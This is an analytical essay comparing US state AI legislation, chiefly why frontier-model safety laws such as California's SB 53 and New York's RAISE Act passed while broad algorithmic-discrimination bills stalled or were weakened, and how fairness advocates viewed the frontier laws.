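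A few weeks after the second failure, Lamont signed SB 1295, which amended the state's data-privacy law and included much of what he had resisted in SB 2. From July 2026, people can opt out of automated profiling that companies use for decisions about matters such as loans, housing and insurance, even if a human also takes part in the decision. Where feasible, they can also question a result, learn the reason for it and see the data behind it. If the decision is about housing, they can correct wrong data and have the company decide again. Companies must write impact assessments for this kind of profiling.

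Connecticut's privacy law would let Dana have the false eviction record corrected and the decision reconsidered, much as either Colorado act would. But it doesn't protect people as employees or job applicants, so it wouldn't cover the hiring tool.

In 2026, Connecticut enacted SB 5, which combines elements of both kinds of law. It requires employment-related disclosures and protects whistleblowers at frontier developers. It does not impose a general duty of reasonable care.

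Law firms disagree about whether Connecticut's SB 5 addresses algorithmic discrimination. Its disclosure duties alone don't, because an employer can meet them without testing its software for bias. The act would go further only to the extent that it also changed the state's employment-discrimination law, which already applies to employers who use software. A disclosure may help an applicant realize that she has a claim under that law.

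### New York's unpassed bills

In New York, the legislator Alex Bores sponsored both the RAISE Act and an algorithmic-discrimination bill. The latter, A 768, was a consumer-protection bill introduced in 2025 and based on the multistate template. It would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Senator Kristen Gonzalez sponsored a stronger bill, S 1169, which would have required independent audits and let individuals sue. Neither A 768 nor S 1169 had passed both houses by June 2025, when the legislature approved RAISE.

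In New York, Bores sponsored both a discrimination bill and a frontier-safety bill in the same chamber and year, with different results. He is unlikely to have lost interest in discrimination between drafting the two, so the state is a useful comparison even though its discrimination bills never reached Governor Hochul.

New York did regulate automated decisions by its own agencies. Hochul signed the LOADinG Act in December 2024, and a chapter amendment then narrowed it. Legislators in many states find it easier to regulate their own agencies than private companies. Texas, for example, kept its disclosure duty for government and dropped it for most businesses. New York City's audit law for hiring software remained the main local rule aimed at private employers.

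### Form and route

| State | Broad bills that stalled | Rules on automated decisions that got through | Frontier-safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | AB 2930 (2024), AB 1018 (2025–2026) | Civil-rights and privacy regulations (2025); SB 947 on discipline and firing, SB 503 on medical software (2026) | SB 53 (2025) |
| Illinois | HB 5116 (2024) | HB 3773 on employment (2024) | SB 315 (2026) |
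| Connecticut | SB 2 (2024 and 2025) | SB 1295 on profiling (2025); employment disclosures in SB 5 (2026) | Whistleblower protection in SB 5 (2026) |
| New York | A 768 and S 1169 (2025) | LOADinG Act on state agencies (2024) | RAISE Act (2025) |

The measures in the second column are not consistently stricter or more lenient than those in the third. Illinois adopted a ban on discriminatory effects that individuals can enforce, while California's Senate wouldn't vote on a bill even after its testing requirements were removed. Connecticut's privacy law and California's privacy regulations were adopted even though both require preventive written assessments.

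Most of the successful private-sector rules extended civil-rights, privacy, labor or other laws that companies already had to follow. The unsuccessful bills would have created a new set of duties for many industries at once. Extending an existing law has practical advantages because a regulator is already in place, courts have interpreted many of the terms, and companies have compliance staff. An amendment is also less conspicuous to opponents. For example, a landlords' association that would fight a new AI act may not notice a change to a privacy law.

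Colorado put its 2024 act inside its Consumer Protection Act and still had to repeal it, so a rule's place in state law can't be the only explanation. The 2024 act used the existing law's penalties and enforcer but created new duties.

The drawback of the indirect route is that protection depends on which old law a state happened to extend. Connecticut's privacy law lets tenants, but not job applicants, have a decision reconsidered. In Illinois, a job applicant can bring a claim over biased software under HB 3773, but Dana would have to rely on older housing law.

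Four states are also a small sample, and Democrats controlled the legislature and governorship in all of them. We can't tell from the comparison whether Governor Youngkin would have signed an amendment to Virginia's civil-rights law in place of HB 2094.

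## Why did the frontier-safety laws fare better?

The frontier-safety laws covered only a handful of companies, and the versions that passed mostly required those companies to publish and follow safety plans that many of them already had. The discrimination bills covered thousands of businesses and usually required them to prevent harm. Both differences probably helped the frontier-safety laws. Party politics, public worry about powerful models and disagreements among AI companies explain some cases better than others, and no single explanation fits all of them.

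### Few companies against many

SB 53 regulates the companies that build AI models, whereas Colorado's 2024 act also regulated the businesses that use them. MultiState, which tracks state bills for lobbyists, says this shift from deployers to developers made SB 53 unusual. The shift matters politically because a vote for a frontier bill upsets a few companies, most of them outside the legislator's district, while a vote for a bill like Colorado's can upset banks, hospitals, landlords and employers at home. Denver's congressional district alone has 22,052 small businesses with employees, according to the *2026 Small Business Profile* from the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy.

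The classic theory of lobbying suggests the opposite. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups organize more easily than large ones. Suppose a law would cost five companies $1 million each, and a $500,000 lobbying campaign would be sure to stop it. Any one of the five would gain by paying for the whole campaign. If the same $5 million were spread across 5,000 companies at $1,000 each, no company would pay for the campaign alone, and each would be tempted to let the others pay.

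The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that a regulation is hard to pass when its costs fall on a few companies and its benefits go to the public at large, because the companies fight it and the public barely notices. SB 53 is that kind of law, so by this theory it should have fared worse than Colorado's act.

Olson also saw that a large group can get around the problem by attracting members with other services and lobbying as a sideline, using the dues it already collects. Chambers of commerce and trade associations work this way. CalChamber's *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025), a comment letter on California's automated-decision rules, opens by noting that the chamber's members account for about a quarter of the state's private-sector jobs. A frontier developer may have more money to spend, but it can't tell legislators that it represents that many jobs.

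A large number of affected businesses helps a bill's opponents only if those businesses are already organized. Landlords, bankers, hospitals and employers all had associations long before anyone wrote an AI bill.

### How many companies?

The best guess is that SB 53 covers about five large developers, with a plausible range of two to eight. Outsiders can't be sure, because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used to train a model. CSIS cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which by May 2026 had identified only three models above 10²⁶ operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. By that count, xAI and OpenAI would be the only large frontier developers. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer by a supporter of the bill, named the same two companies in 2025.

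Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but it also states that no current model reaches the threshold, which would mean the law covers no one. The estimate of five to eight is probably closer. Anthropic published a plan for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), although none of its models is in Epoch's count. Few other companies are likely to reach the threshold by accident, since a training run of that size cost about $70 million in mid-2024, by one estimate.

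The businesses covered by Colorado's 2024 act are harder to count because it applied to any business that used AI in a consequential decision. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Small Business Economic Profile* (2022) counts 126,038 firms in the state with 1 to 19 employees and 14,624 larger firms with fewer than 500. The office's *2025 Small Business Profile* (2025) reports that small businesses make up 99.5% of Colorado's roughly 730,000 businesses, which leaves about 3,700 with 500 or more employees. Together, these come to about 144,000 employers. The Common Sense Institute (2025), a free-market think tank in Colorado, thought most employers connected to the state would fall under the act.

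That is an upper limit for employers, because many of them don't use AI to make decisions about people, and those with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the heaviest duties. If a third of the firms with 20 to 499 employees have at least 50, about 8,600 employers were large enough for the full duties. If one employer in ten used a covered system, about 14,000 would have had at least some duties, including about 860 with the full duties. If half did, the numbers would be about 72,000 and 4,300.

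These shares are only illustrations, and they leave out landlords with no employees and out-of-state companies that serve Coloradans. But even the lowest figure, 860, is more than 100 times the highest estimate for SB 53.

### What would compliance cost?

Nobody has published a careful cost estimate for both SB 53 and Colorado's act using the same method. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) comes closest, comparing official estimates for two rules similar to these laws. They are California's privacy regulations on automated decisions and a federal rule, proposed under President Biden, that would have required frontier developers to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The table adds the Common Sense Institute's estimate for Colorado.

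| Rule | Who made the estimate | Companies | Cost or time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's automated-decision regulations | Economists working for the state | 13,082 to 52,326 | 240–360 hours, or $21,874–$32,810, in the first year | 3.1 to 18.8 million hours |
| Proposed federal reports on frontier models | Commerce Department | 0 to 15 | About 333 hours a year if there are 15 | 5,000 hours a year |
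| Colorado's 2024 act, personnel decisions only | Common Sense Institute | Most employers | About $340–$690 if spread over 144,000 employers | $49.7–$99.4 million |

The first two estimates are almost the same per company, but the totals differ by a factor of at least 600 because California's rules cover far more companies.

Trade groups objected that the estimate of 5,000 hours for the federal rule was far too low, and SB 53's frameworks and transparency reports may well take longer to write than a survey takes to complete. But the companies can afford the work. One executive guessed that the federal reports could cost a company up to $815,500 a year, which is about 0.16% of revenue for a developer just above SB 53's $500 million threshold. By California's estimate, a business with $5 million in revenue would spend 0.4% to 0.7% of it on compliance in the first year.

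Rinehart's long-run totals are less reliable. Using the state's numbers, he puts the ten-year cost of the automated-decision rules alone at $18 billion to $28 billion. But the state's figures of $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year add up to $2.0 billion to $3.1 billion, so his totals seem to be about ten times too high. The state estimated the ten-year cost of the whole package, which includes cybersecurity audits, at $9.7 billion before it narrowed the rules and $4.8 billion afterward, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025).

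The Common Sense Institute published its estimates in August 2025, the month of Colorado's special session. Its figure for personnel decisions assumes that employers would spend 5% to 10% more on HR technology. Based on its inputs, spending before the increase is about $236 a worker, so the total implies 4.2 million workers. The SBA's figures suggest that Colorado has about 2.5 million private-sector employees, which would reduce the estimate for personnel decisions to about $29 million to $58 million.

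The institute also warned that Colorado could lose about 40,000 jobs in six industries by 2030. It reached that number by assuming that the act would raise production costs by 1%, a figure it chose partly because it had little data. Its estimate of 30,359 jobs lost in the wider technology sector is weaker still. A study of Europe's privacy law had found a drop of about 40% in the money raised per venture-capital deal, and the institute applied a cut of that size to the growth of Colorado's whole technology sector. The institute mostly left out benefits to the people the act would have protected.

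Even legislators who doubted these totals had reason to worry about the act, because a landlord in their district could tell them she had never written an impact assessment and would have to pay someone to do it.

### Disclosure instead of a duty to prevent harm

A company knows whether it has published a required document, but it may not find out whether it took reasonable care until something goes wrong and a court decides. This explanation implies that disclosure laws pass and duties of care fail, whichever kind of harm they address.

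Phillips-Robins and Singer observe that the frontier bills of 2025 focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. That bill's penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and 30% for repeat offenses, according to the California Legislature. If the computing power cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for a repeat offense. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and a disaster caused by a company's model is not in itself a violation.

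The same thing happened outside California. In New York, Governor Hochul removed the RAISE Act's ban on unreasonably risky releases and kept the disclosure and reporting rules. Colorado removed its duty of reasonable care and kept its requirements for notices, explanations and human review. Connecticut passed disclosure rules for employers after a broader bill failed twice. Unlike the number of companies covered, this explanation therefore accounts for differences both within each kind of law and between the two kinds.

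Disclosure laws still leave companies with some legal uncertainty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that it is unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework under SB 53, though a developer can limit its exposure by promising less.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) suggests why rules for general-purpose models tend to be lighter. A hiring tool has one job, so a legislator can say what it should do and an auditor can check its predictions against known results. A general-purpose model might write a contract, a children's story or computer code, and what these uses share is mainly technical features of the model, such as the computing power behind it. According to the paper, rules based on such features end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance."

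If they are right, technical difficulty can't explain why the discrimination bills failed. Testing whether a tenant score treats Black and white applicants differently is a much better-defined problem than testing whether a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon.

### Turning existing practice into law

Brookings argues that much of SB 53 writes into law what major companies already claim to do, which puts their competitors under the same rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies by December 2025. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the five companies that SB 53 most likely covers.

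This explanation is more specific than the one about disclosure. If it is right, legislators should find it easier to require a document that companies already publish than a new one. The history of SB 53 supports this. The July 2025 draft would have made developers publish risk assessments of models they used only internally. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that no major developer was doing this at the time. Legislators replaced that requirement with one to give the state confidential summaries.

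The law may still have changed what companies do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that the same five companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also finds that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. Publishing frameworks is easy to write into law because the practice is flexible enough for each company to keep its own version.

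The companies' existing safety practices also have political causes. They signed the Seoul commitments at a summit that governments had organized, knowing regulation might follow. CSIS describes company policies and government rules as developing together. The companies' safety policies may have made the laws easier to pass, but the prospect of laws may have been one reason the companies wrote those policies.

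Very few deployers covered by the discrimination laws had comparable practices. Lenders were a partial exception, since federal law already required them to explain rejections. Illinois's HB 3773 also fits the explanation if "existing practice" includes what the law already required, because employers there were already liable for discrimination. But each time the term is broadened like this, the explanation becomes harder to disprove.

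### Party politics and disparate impact

Many conservatives and libertarians object to disparate-impact rules in principle. Reason Foundation's *Colorado's attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won't protect consumers* argues that the 2024 act departed from existing law in Colorado, where most discrimination claims require proof of intent. The Trump administration also argued in court against the act's disparate-impact standard. Frontier-safety laws aren't open to that argument because they don't mention race or sex.

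If this were the main reason, Republicans would block the discrimination bills and Democrats would pass them. Texas fits this pattern, since its Republican legislature changed the bill to an intent standard and then passed it almost unanimously. Colorado partly fits, because Republicans supported the 2026 act after it dropped the duty to prevent discrimination.

But Democrats stopped or weakened most of the other bills. Governor Lamont threatened to veto Connecticut's, California's Democratic legislature never passed AB 2930 or AB 1018, and New York's discrimination bills never reached Governor Hochul. Governor Polis, who complained that Colorado's act ignored intent, is also a Democrat. Even Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, based his veto on jobs, existing law and the burden on startups.

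It is also hard to say how frontier bills would do in Republican states, because none has enacted one. Phillips-Robins and Singer describe a Michigan bill by Sarah Lightner, a Republican, that would require safety plans, whistleblower protections and outside audits, but CSIS reported in mid-2026 that the bill was not close to final approval.

Party politics explains the federal attack on Colorado and the change in Texas fairly well, but not why states run by Democrats enacted frontier-safety laws and set aside broad discrimination bills.

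### Public concern

Growing worry about powerful models may have made frontier laws more popular. If so, later bills should have done better than earlier ones, and on the whole they did. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed SB 53 in 2025. Illinois added audits in May 2026, a month after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos.

The polling doesn't show that voter support is why the frontier-safety laws fared better. Gross reports in *California v Colorado* that a large majority of Californians supported SB 1047, including 64% of voters who worked in technology. Newsom vetoed it anyway. Teri Olle, whose organization helped develop the bill, told Gross that officials seemed to want AI regulation but had a "not here, not now" attitude.

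Support for SB 1047 also doesn't show whether voters preferred it to a law about hiring software. Jeff Le, a technology-policy consultant, told Gross that people were "really worried about artificial intelligence," but that worry could help either kind of bill. Pollsters could test this by describing both kinds of bill, with their likely costs, to the same people and asking how much each mattered to them. A governor may care less about a bill's popularity than about how many voters would punish him for vetoing it.

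Concern among experts and officials might have mattered more. The California working group's June 2025 report, for example, gave Newsom a reason to sign a new bill after vetoing an earlier one. Yet Hochul weakened the RAISE Act six months after that report, so greater concern didn't always lead to a stronger law.

### When AI companies disagree

Legislators are less likely to believe a trade group's claim that a requirement is impossible to meet if a company subject to it supports the bill. Anthropic supported SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 315.

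Not all AI companies supported the frontier-safety bills. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records that Meta lobbied against SB 1047 and opposed the RAISE Act through affiliated groups, including Tech:NYC and CCIA. xAI took no public position on SB 53.

A company's support for a bill depends partly on what the bill requires. The company might think the bill is right, or it might expect the bill to cost it little and make its competitors adopt the same precautions. According to Brookings, Anthropic noted that SB 53 largely matched what it already did. If legislators had kept a duty of care in SB 53, they might have lost Anthropic's endorsement as well as the governor's signature.

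SB 1047 also shows that a split within the industry isn't enough to get a bill signed. Newsom vetoed it even though Elon Musk had endorsed it and Anthropic had written that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs.

In Colorado, the liability dispute between developers and deployers made a deal harder. If a software vendor says that landlords should be liable, for example, the landlords have one more reason to oppose the bill. Anthropic and Meta, by contrast, disagreed about whether developers should have certain duties at all. If Anthropic accepts a duty, legislators can impose it on Meta too.

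### Testing the explanations

The table applies each explanation to eight cases, including the hardest to explain. "Yes" means the explanation would have led you to expect the outcome, and a dash means it makes no clear prediction.

| Case and outcome | Few companies | Disclosure | Existing practice | Disparate impact and party | Public concern | Developer support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
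| California SB 53, enacted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, weakened and enacted | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted with audits | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado SB 26-189, enacted | No | Yes | No | Partly | – | – |
| Connecticut SB 5, employment disclosures, enacted | No | Yes | No | Yes | – | – |
| Illinois HB 3773, enacted | No | No | Partly | Yes | – | – |
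| California AB 1018, weakened and stalled | Yes | No | Yes | No | – | – |

Several of these answers are debatable, so adding up the "yes" cells wouldn't prove much. The mismatches are more useful.

SB 1047 is weaker evidence against the first explanation than it appears, because the bill affected more than a few developers. Phillips-Robins and Singer explain that cloud-computing providers would have had to monitor customers who might be training large models. Critics feared that this would lead to surveillance and force businesses to share information with competitors. CSIS notes that the bill also placed duties on auditors, and experts told its researchers that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome. Open-source developers worried about the shutdown requirement. The 165 organizations that opposed the bill therefore included many that SB 53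 does not regulate.

Colorado's and Connecticut's disclosure rules are harder to reconcile with that explanation, because both passed even though they cover large numbers of businesses. The number of companies a law covers seems to affect how demanding it can be more than whether a state can pass it.

Illinois's audit requirement goes beyond disclosure, so it is the main evidence against the idea that only disclosure requirements pass. But it still lets the company decide what level of risk is acceptable. Illinois didn't revive the ban on risky releases that New York had dropped, and none of the later state bills that CSIS compared included SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

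HB 3773 and AB 1018 are the clearest counterexamples to the disclosure explanation. HB 3773 passed even though it made employers liable for discriminatory results. AB 1018 had lost its testing and audit requirements by August 2026 but still didn't get a vote.

The consequences of a bill's failure, which none of the six explanations covers, probably helped Colorado's replacement act pass while the similar AB 1018 stalled. They may also have helped in Illinois, where blocking SB 315 would have spared the largest developers the audits but not the framework that California already required.

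### Is CSIS right that modest bills pass?

CSIS concludes that the strongest frontier bills failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law." This describes California and New York well.

Illinois is a partial exception, as CSIS acknowledges, because SB 315 went beyond companies' normal practice by requiring annual outside audits. SB 315 was still modest compared with SB 1047.

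Modest requirements don't guarantee that a bill will pass, either. Massachusetts S. 2630 closely resembles SB 53, and CSIS reported in mid-2026 that it had not yet passed. AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, is another example. Calling a bill modest after it has passed also risks circular reasoning. A fair test would rate each bill's requirements before anyone knew the result.

CSIS compared only frontier bills, so its finding can't by itself explain why the discrimination bills did worse. It can be extended to them by counting what companies already do because of other laws, as well as what they do by habit. On this account, laws fare worse the more new work they require. Frontier developers already had safety policies, and Illinois employers already had to avoid discriminating. Colorado's landlords and small lenders would have needed risk-management programs and yearly impact assessments,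 which most of them had never written.

### How much can so few cases tell us?

MultiState counted 12 AI safety bills in nine states in 2025, compared with 33 bills like Colorado's. Two of the 12, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, became law that year, and none of the 33 seems to have passed with its main duties intact. If the two successes had fallen at random among the 45 bills, both would have been safety bills about one time in 15 (12/45 × 11/44 ≈ 0.067). That result is unlikely but quite possible by chance, and the calculation assumes that each bill's fate was independent of the others'.

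The three frontier laws are closer to one success and two adaptations than to three independent successes, because Hochul started from California's text and Illinois legislators copied from both states. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect," in which other states moved toward a workable text once one state had it. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call New York's change a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect." If Newsom had vetoed SB 53, Hochul might have vetoed the RAISE Act or signed a very different version, and Illinois might have had nothing to copy.

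The discrimination bills shared a template too. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Colorado's act closely followed Connecticut's SB 2. Colorado's trouble with the template gave governors and lobbyists elsewhere a reason to avoid it. One badly drafted template could have hurt many bills, even if voters and legislators did not object to the goal.

Several frontier rules also involved some of the same people. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, co-wrote the California working group's report and helped lead work on Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI. CSIS adds that many of the same civil-society groups took part in both the European and the state efforts, and that the same philanthropies funded some of them. The apparent agreement among governments may therefore partly reflect agreement within a small community.

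The likely causes also occur together. SB 53 covers few companies, relies on disclosure, follows existing practice and had a developer's support, so we can't tell from its success which of these mattered most.

The best evidence that a duty to prevent harm was itself a major obstacle comes from comparing versions of the same law. California, New York and Colorado each started with a bill that imposed this duty and ended with a law that didn't. Narrower coverage can't explain all three changes, because Colorado's new act still covers thousands of businesses and New York's law still covers the largest developers. But legislators also cut penalties, audits or impact assessments in the same revisions, so removing the duty alone might not have been enough.

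## Did fairness advocates think the frontier-safety laws left discrimination out?

Some did, and they were right about the text, because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to do anything about discrimination. But the clearest complaints came in 2024 and were about SB 1047. A year later, several of the groups pushing hardest for a discrimination law in California supported SB 53.

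People who call a frontier-safety law a "carve-out" may mean that its definition of catastrophic risk excludes discrimination, that it stops other governments from acting on discrimination, or that legislators who pass it will feel they have dealt with AI and lose interest in other AI issues. The texts of the laws can settle most of the argument over definitions and legal effects, but whether legislators will lose interest is harder to test.

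### What counts as catastrophic

Under SB 53, a harm is catastrophic only if it is large and comes from a single incident of a listed kind, involving weapons, crime or loss of control (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025).

Medicine probably offers the best case for counting discrimination. In April 2025, supporters of AB 1018, California's broad discrimination bill, cited health-care software that had significantly underestimated Black patients' needs (EPIC's *AB 1018 Letter of Support* (2025)). Suppose a hospital chain used a frontier model to decide who needed extra care, and 60 Black patients became seriously ill because the model ranked them too low. That is more than 50 people, but it still wouldn't meet the definition, because the harm built up over many separate decisions, nobody made a weapon, and the model committed no crime and stayed under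 control. Biased hiring and lending are even further from the definition, since they don't usually cause physical injury.

The same definition limits the rest of the act, so a developer's published framework can leave out bias. A developer that exaggerates how fair its model is doesn't break SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, though it might break consumer-protection law. SB 53 also doesn't protect an engineer on the safety team who tells the attorney general that a model ranks Black job applicants lower.

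The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was slightly broader, because its definition of "critical harm" ends with a catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. A court might have stretched this to cover the hospital if enough patients had died, but on the basis of the deaths rather than the bias. The bill never mentions discrimination. Both California bills come closest to addressing fairness in their plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable."

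New York's legislators didn't address discrimination in the RAISE Act, and Governor Hochul's amendments only brought the act closer to California's law (Gluck 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*).

Committee staff in California knew that SB 53 left out bias. They listed it among the harms that general-purpose AI had already caused, and they described loss of control and widespread harm by malicious users as less established. SB 53 nevertheless covers only the less established kind of danger. The reason seems to be that Governor Newsom's working group advised legislators to concentrate on "marginal risk," meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology. For example, a landlord can discriminate without a frontier model, but an untrained person who wants to make a new pathogen might need one.

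That is a fair reason to keep discrimination out of a law about frontier models, but Dana still needs some other law that requires the landlord to check his tenant scores.

### New America's account of SB 1047

One think tank, New America, thought SB 1047 did cover discrimination. Its *What U.S. Policymakers Should Know about California’s and Colorado’s AI Legislation* (August 26, 2024) states that both SB 1047 and the Colorado AI Act "strongly emphasize preventing algorithmic discrimination." It adds that SB 1047 would have made developers reduce the risk of discrimination and disclose that risk to deployers and to a state "Frontier Model Division."

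The bill the legislature passed that week contains no such duty or division. New America was probably working partly from an older draft, because it also quotes a "reasonable assurance" standard where the final text has "reasonable care." An earlier version required cloud-computing companies and frontier developers to avoid "price discrimination," according to a summary from the California State Senate. That means charging customers different prices for the same thing and has nothing to do with race or sex. This requirement may be the source of the mistake, but this is a guess.

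Other readers correctly distinguished frontier-safety legislation from efforts against discrimination. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) contrasted SB 1047 with state efforts against discrimination. In *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law firm Goodwin described SB 53 as focused on catastrophic risk "rather than more immediate risks such as bias."

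New America also worried that SB 1047 would hinder fairness work. Developers often make a model's answers less biased by fine-tuning it, or training it further on selected data, and this could have brought the modified model under the bill. Under the final text, fine-tuning could have done so only if it cost more than $10 million, so a university lab that spent $50,000 making a model fairer would have had nothing to file.

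### Do the frontier laws block other rules?

SB 1047's duties were "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law," so a developer couldn't have used the bill as a defense to a discrimination claim.

SB 53 voids only recent local rules about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, a narrower change than the committee's short description, "preemption of local regulation of frontier models," suggests. An Oakland order that OpenAI test its models for help with bioweapons would be void, but SB 53 wouldn't stop the city from ordering landlords to test tenant scores for racial bias, though other state laws might. Even an order that OpenAI test its own models for racial bias would probably survive SB 53, because bias isn't a catastrophic risk.

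State regulation of discrimination has continued. California's employment regulations on automated systems took effect two days after Newsom signed SB 53, and in 2026 he signed SB 947, on firing and discipline, and SB 503, on bias in medical software.

New York's final act doesn't address local rules, so New York City can keep requiring audits of hiring software. The charge fits Illinois better, because SB 315 bars local regulation of frontier models in general. If Chicago required developers to test those models for racial bias, a developer could argue that the ordinance was void. But Illinois's ban on discriminatory hiring software is a state law, so the limit on local rules doesn't affect it.

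### Who made the charge

The most quoted version of this criticism came from Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who opposed SB 1047. On August 7, 2024, she wrote to Senator Scott Wiener that his bill was skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks," including discrimination. The letter is on the website of the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), of which she was the senior member.

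Lofgren had other objections, mainly that the bill would discourage open-source releases and could drive companies out of California. Adding a section on hiring software wouldn't have met those objections, so her letter is weak evidence of whether fairness advocates wanted the bill to pass. A day earlier, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, another opponent, had complained in Fortune's *Godmother of AI says California’s AI bill will harm US ecosystem* (2024) that the bill failed to address "very real issues," but she too was mainly concerned about harm to universities, small companies and open-source developers.

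Among people who work on discrimination, Alex Hanna made this criticism most directly. She was head of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a nonprofit founded by former Google AI ethics researchers. In September 2024 she told CalMatters that SB 1047 showed legislators had paid too much attention to existential risk and too little to specific forms of discrimination. The bill "got the most noise for God knows what reason," she said. She would have preferred a ban on facial recognition in criminal investigations, where it had already led to racial discrimination, and standards for potentially discriminatory technology that government contractors use.

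Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, was more positive. She told ABC News it was "great to see" a California bill, apparently SB 1047, focus on preventing harm before products reach the market, but pointed out that biased algorithms for setting pay and granting access to health care remained unaddressed (AI Now Institute's *What to know about landmark AI regulations proposed in California*). She was harsher about Congress, and thought "fear-mongering about future AI harms" could distract legislators from what they could do immediately. She also called audits a weak basis for regulation, because underfunded outsiders would have to police some of the world's richest companies (AI Now Institute's *Big Tech Moves Fast. DC Doesn't*). Those remarks weren't about state laws, but her point about audits would apply to the audit provision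 Illinois later adopted.

Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which lobbied for California's discrimination bills, had the most mixed reaction. Just after AB 2930 failed, she told CalMatters that its defeat was one reason California still had "gaping holes" in its AI rules. She was angry about the defeat, but she had wanted both bills and called the passage of SB 1047 important progress.

Veena Dubal, a law professor at UC Irvine who studies technology and marginalized workers, was just as disappointed about AB 2930. She blamed the power of "tech capital" in California politics and didn't suggest that SB 1047 had taken AB 2930's place.

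Some of this disagreement is about the word "existential." In a 2023 speech, Vice President Kamala Harris described a senior who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" A supporter of AB 2930 quotes the line in Tech Policy Press' *Time for California to Act on Algorithmic Discrimination*. It's a good reply to anyone who thinks only extinction matters, but SB 1047's supporters could agree with it and still want models checked for bioweapon risks.

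It is hard to say how common Hanna's view was, because these statements are mostly from California and mostly about a bill that Newsom vetoed. They don't show what national groups such as the ACLU thought of SB 53, or how advocates in New York and Illinois saw their own states' laws.

### Wiener's reply

Wiener answered Lofgren four days later in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He denied that the risks were hypothetical, citing experts who thought advanced models were getting close to being useful for building biological weapons. He also denied that the bill came at the expense of more immediate concerns. Congress often packs many proposals into one large bill, he wrote, but California's legislature considers them "one by one," and nobody expects a single bill to solve every part of a problem.

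He then listed nine other AI bills he supported that addressed discrimination, deepfakes or misinformation. He noted that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 were also fighting some or all of those bills. CalMatters reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against both SB 1047 and AB 2930.

This is a good answer to the complaint about SB 1047's scope, since a bill can leave a problem to another bill without ignoring it. But the answer depends on the other bill passing. Only one of the nine bills Wiener cited, AB 2930, dealt with discrimination in decisions about people, and it failed 20 days after he sent the letter.

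Wiener's votes match what he wrote. In July 2025 he voted for AB 1018 in the Senate Judiciary Committee, which approved it 11–2, according to the floor analysis in CalMatters' bill database. His vote makes it less likely that he wanted to kill the bill when he moved it to the inactive file two months later.

Others outside the legislature treated the two kinds of bill as complementary. Gerard de Graaf, who ran the European Union's San Francisco office, encouraged legislators to pass SB 1047, AB 2930 and a bill on labeling AI-generated content. He told CalMatters that the three together would achieve most of what the EU AI Act is meant to do. Joep Meindertsma, who heads the campaign group PauseAI and supported SB 1047, was pleased that so many other AI bills had also passed.

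### Who supported SB 53 and AB 1018?

In September 2025, the same legislature was considering SB 53 and AB 1018, and staff published the two bills' lists of supporters within three days of each other.

| | SB 53 | AB 1018 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries on the support list | 56 | 57 |
| Sponsors | Encode Justice, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action | SEIU California, TechEquity Action |
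| Supporters of both | SEIU California, TechEquity Action, California Federation of Labor Unions, Common Sense Media, Economic Security California Action, Oakland Privacy, Tech Oversight | The same seven |
| Examples found on one list only | Anthropic, Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research, Center for AI and Digital Policy | Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights of the San Francisco Bay Area, Asian Americans Advancing Justice Southern California, Equal Rights Advocates, Fair Housing Advocates of Northern California, Greenlining Institute, EPIC, Consumer Reports |
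| Entries opposed, or opposed unless amended | 9 | More than 80 |

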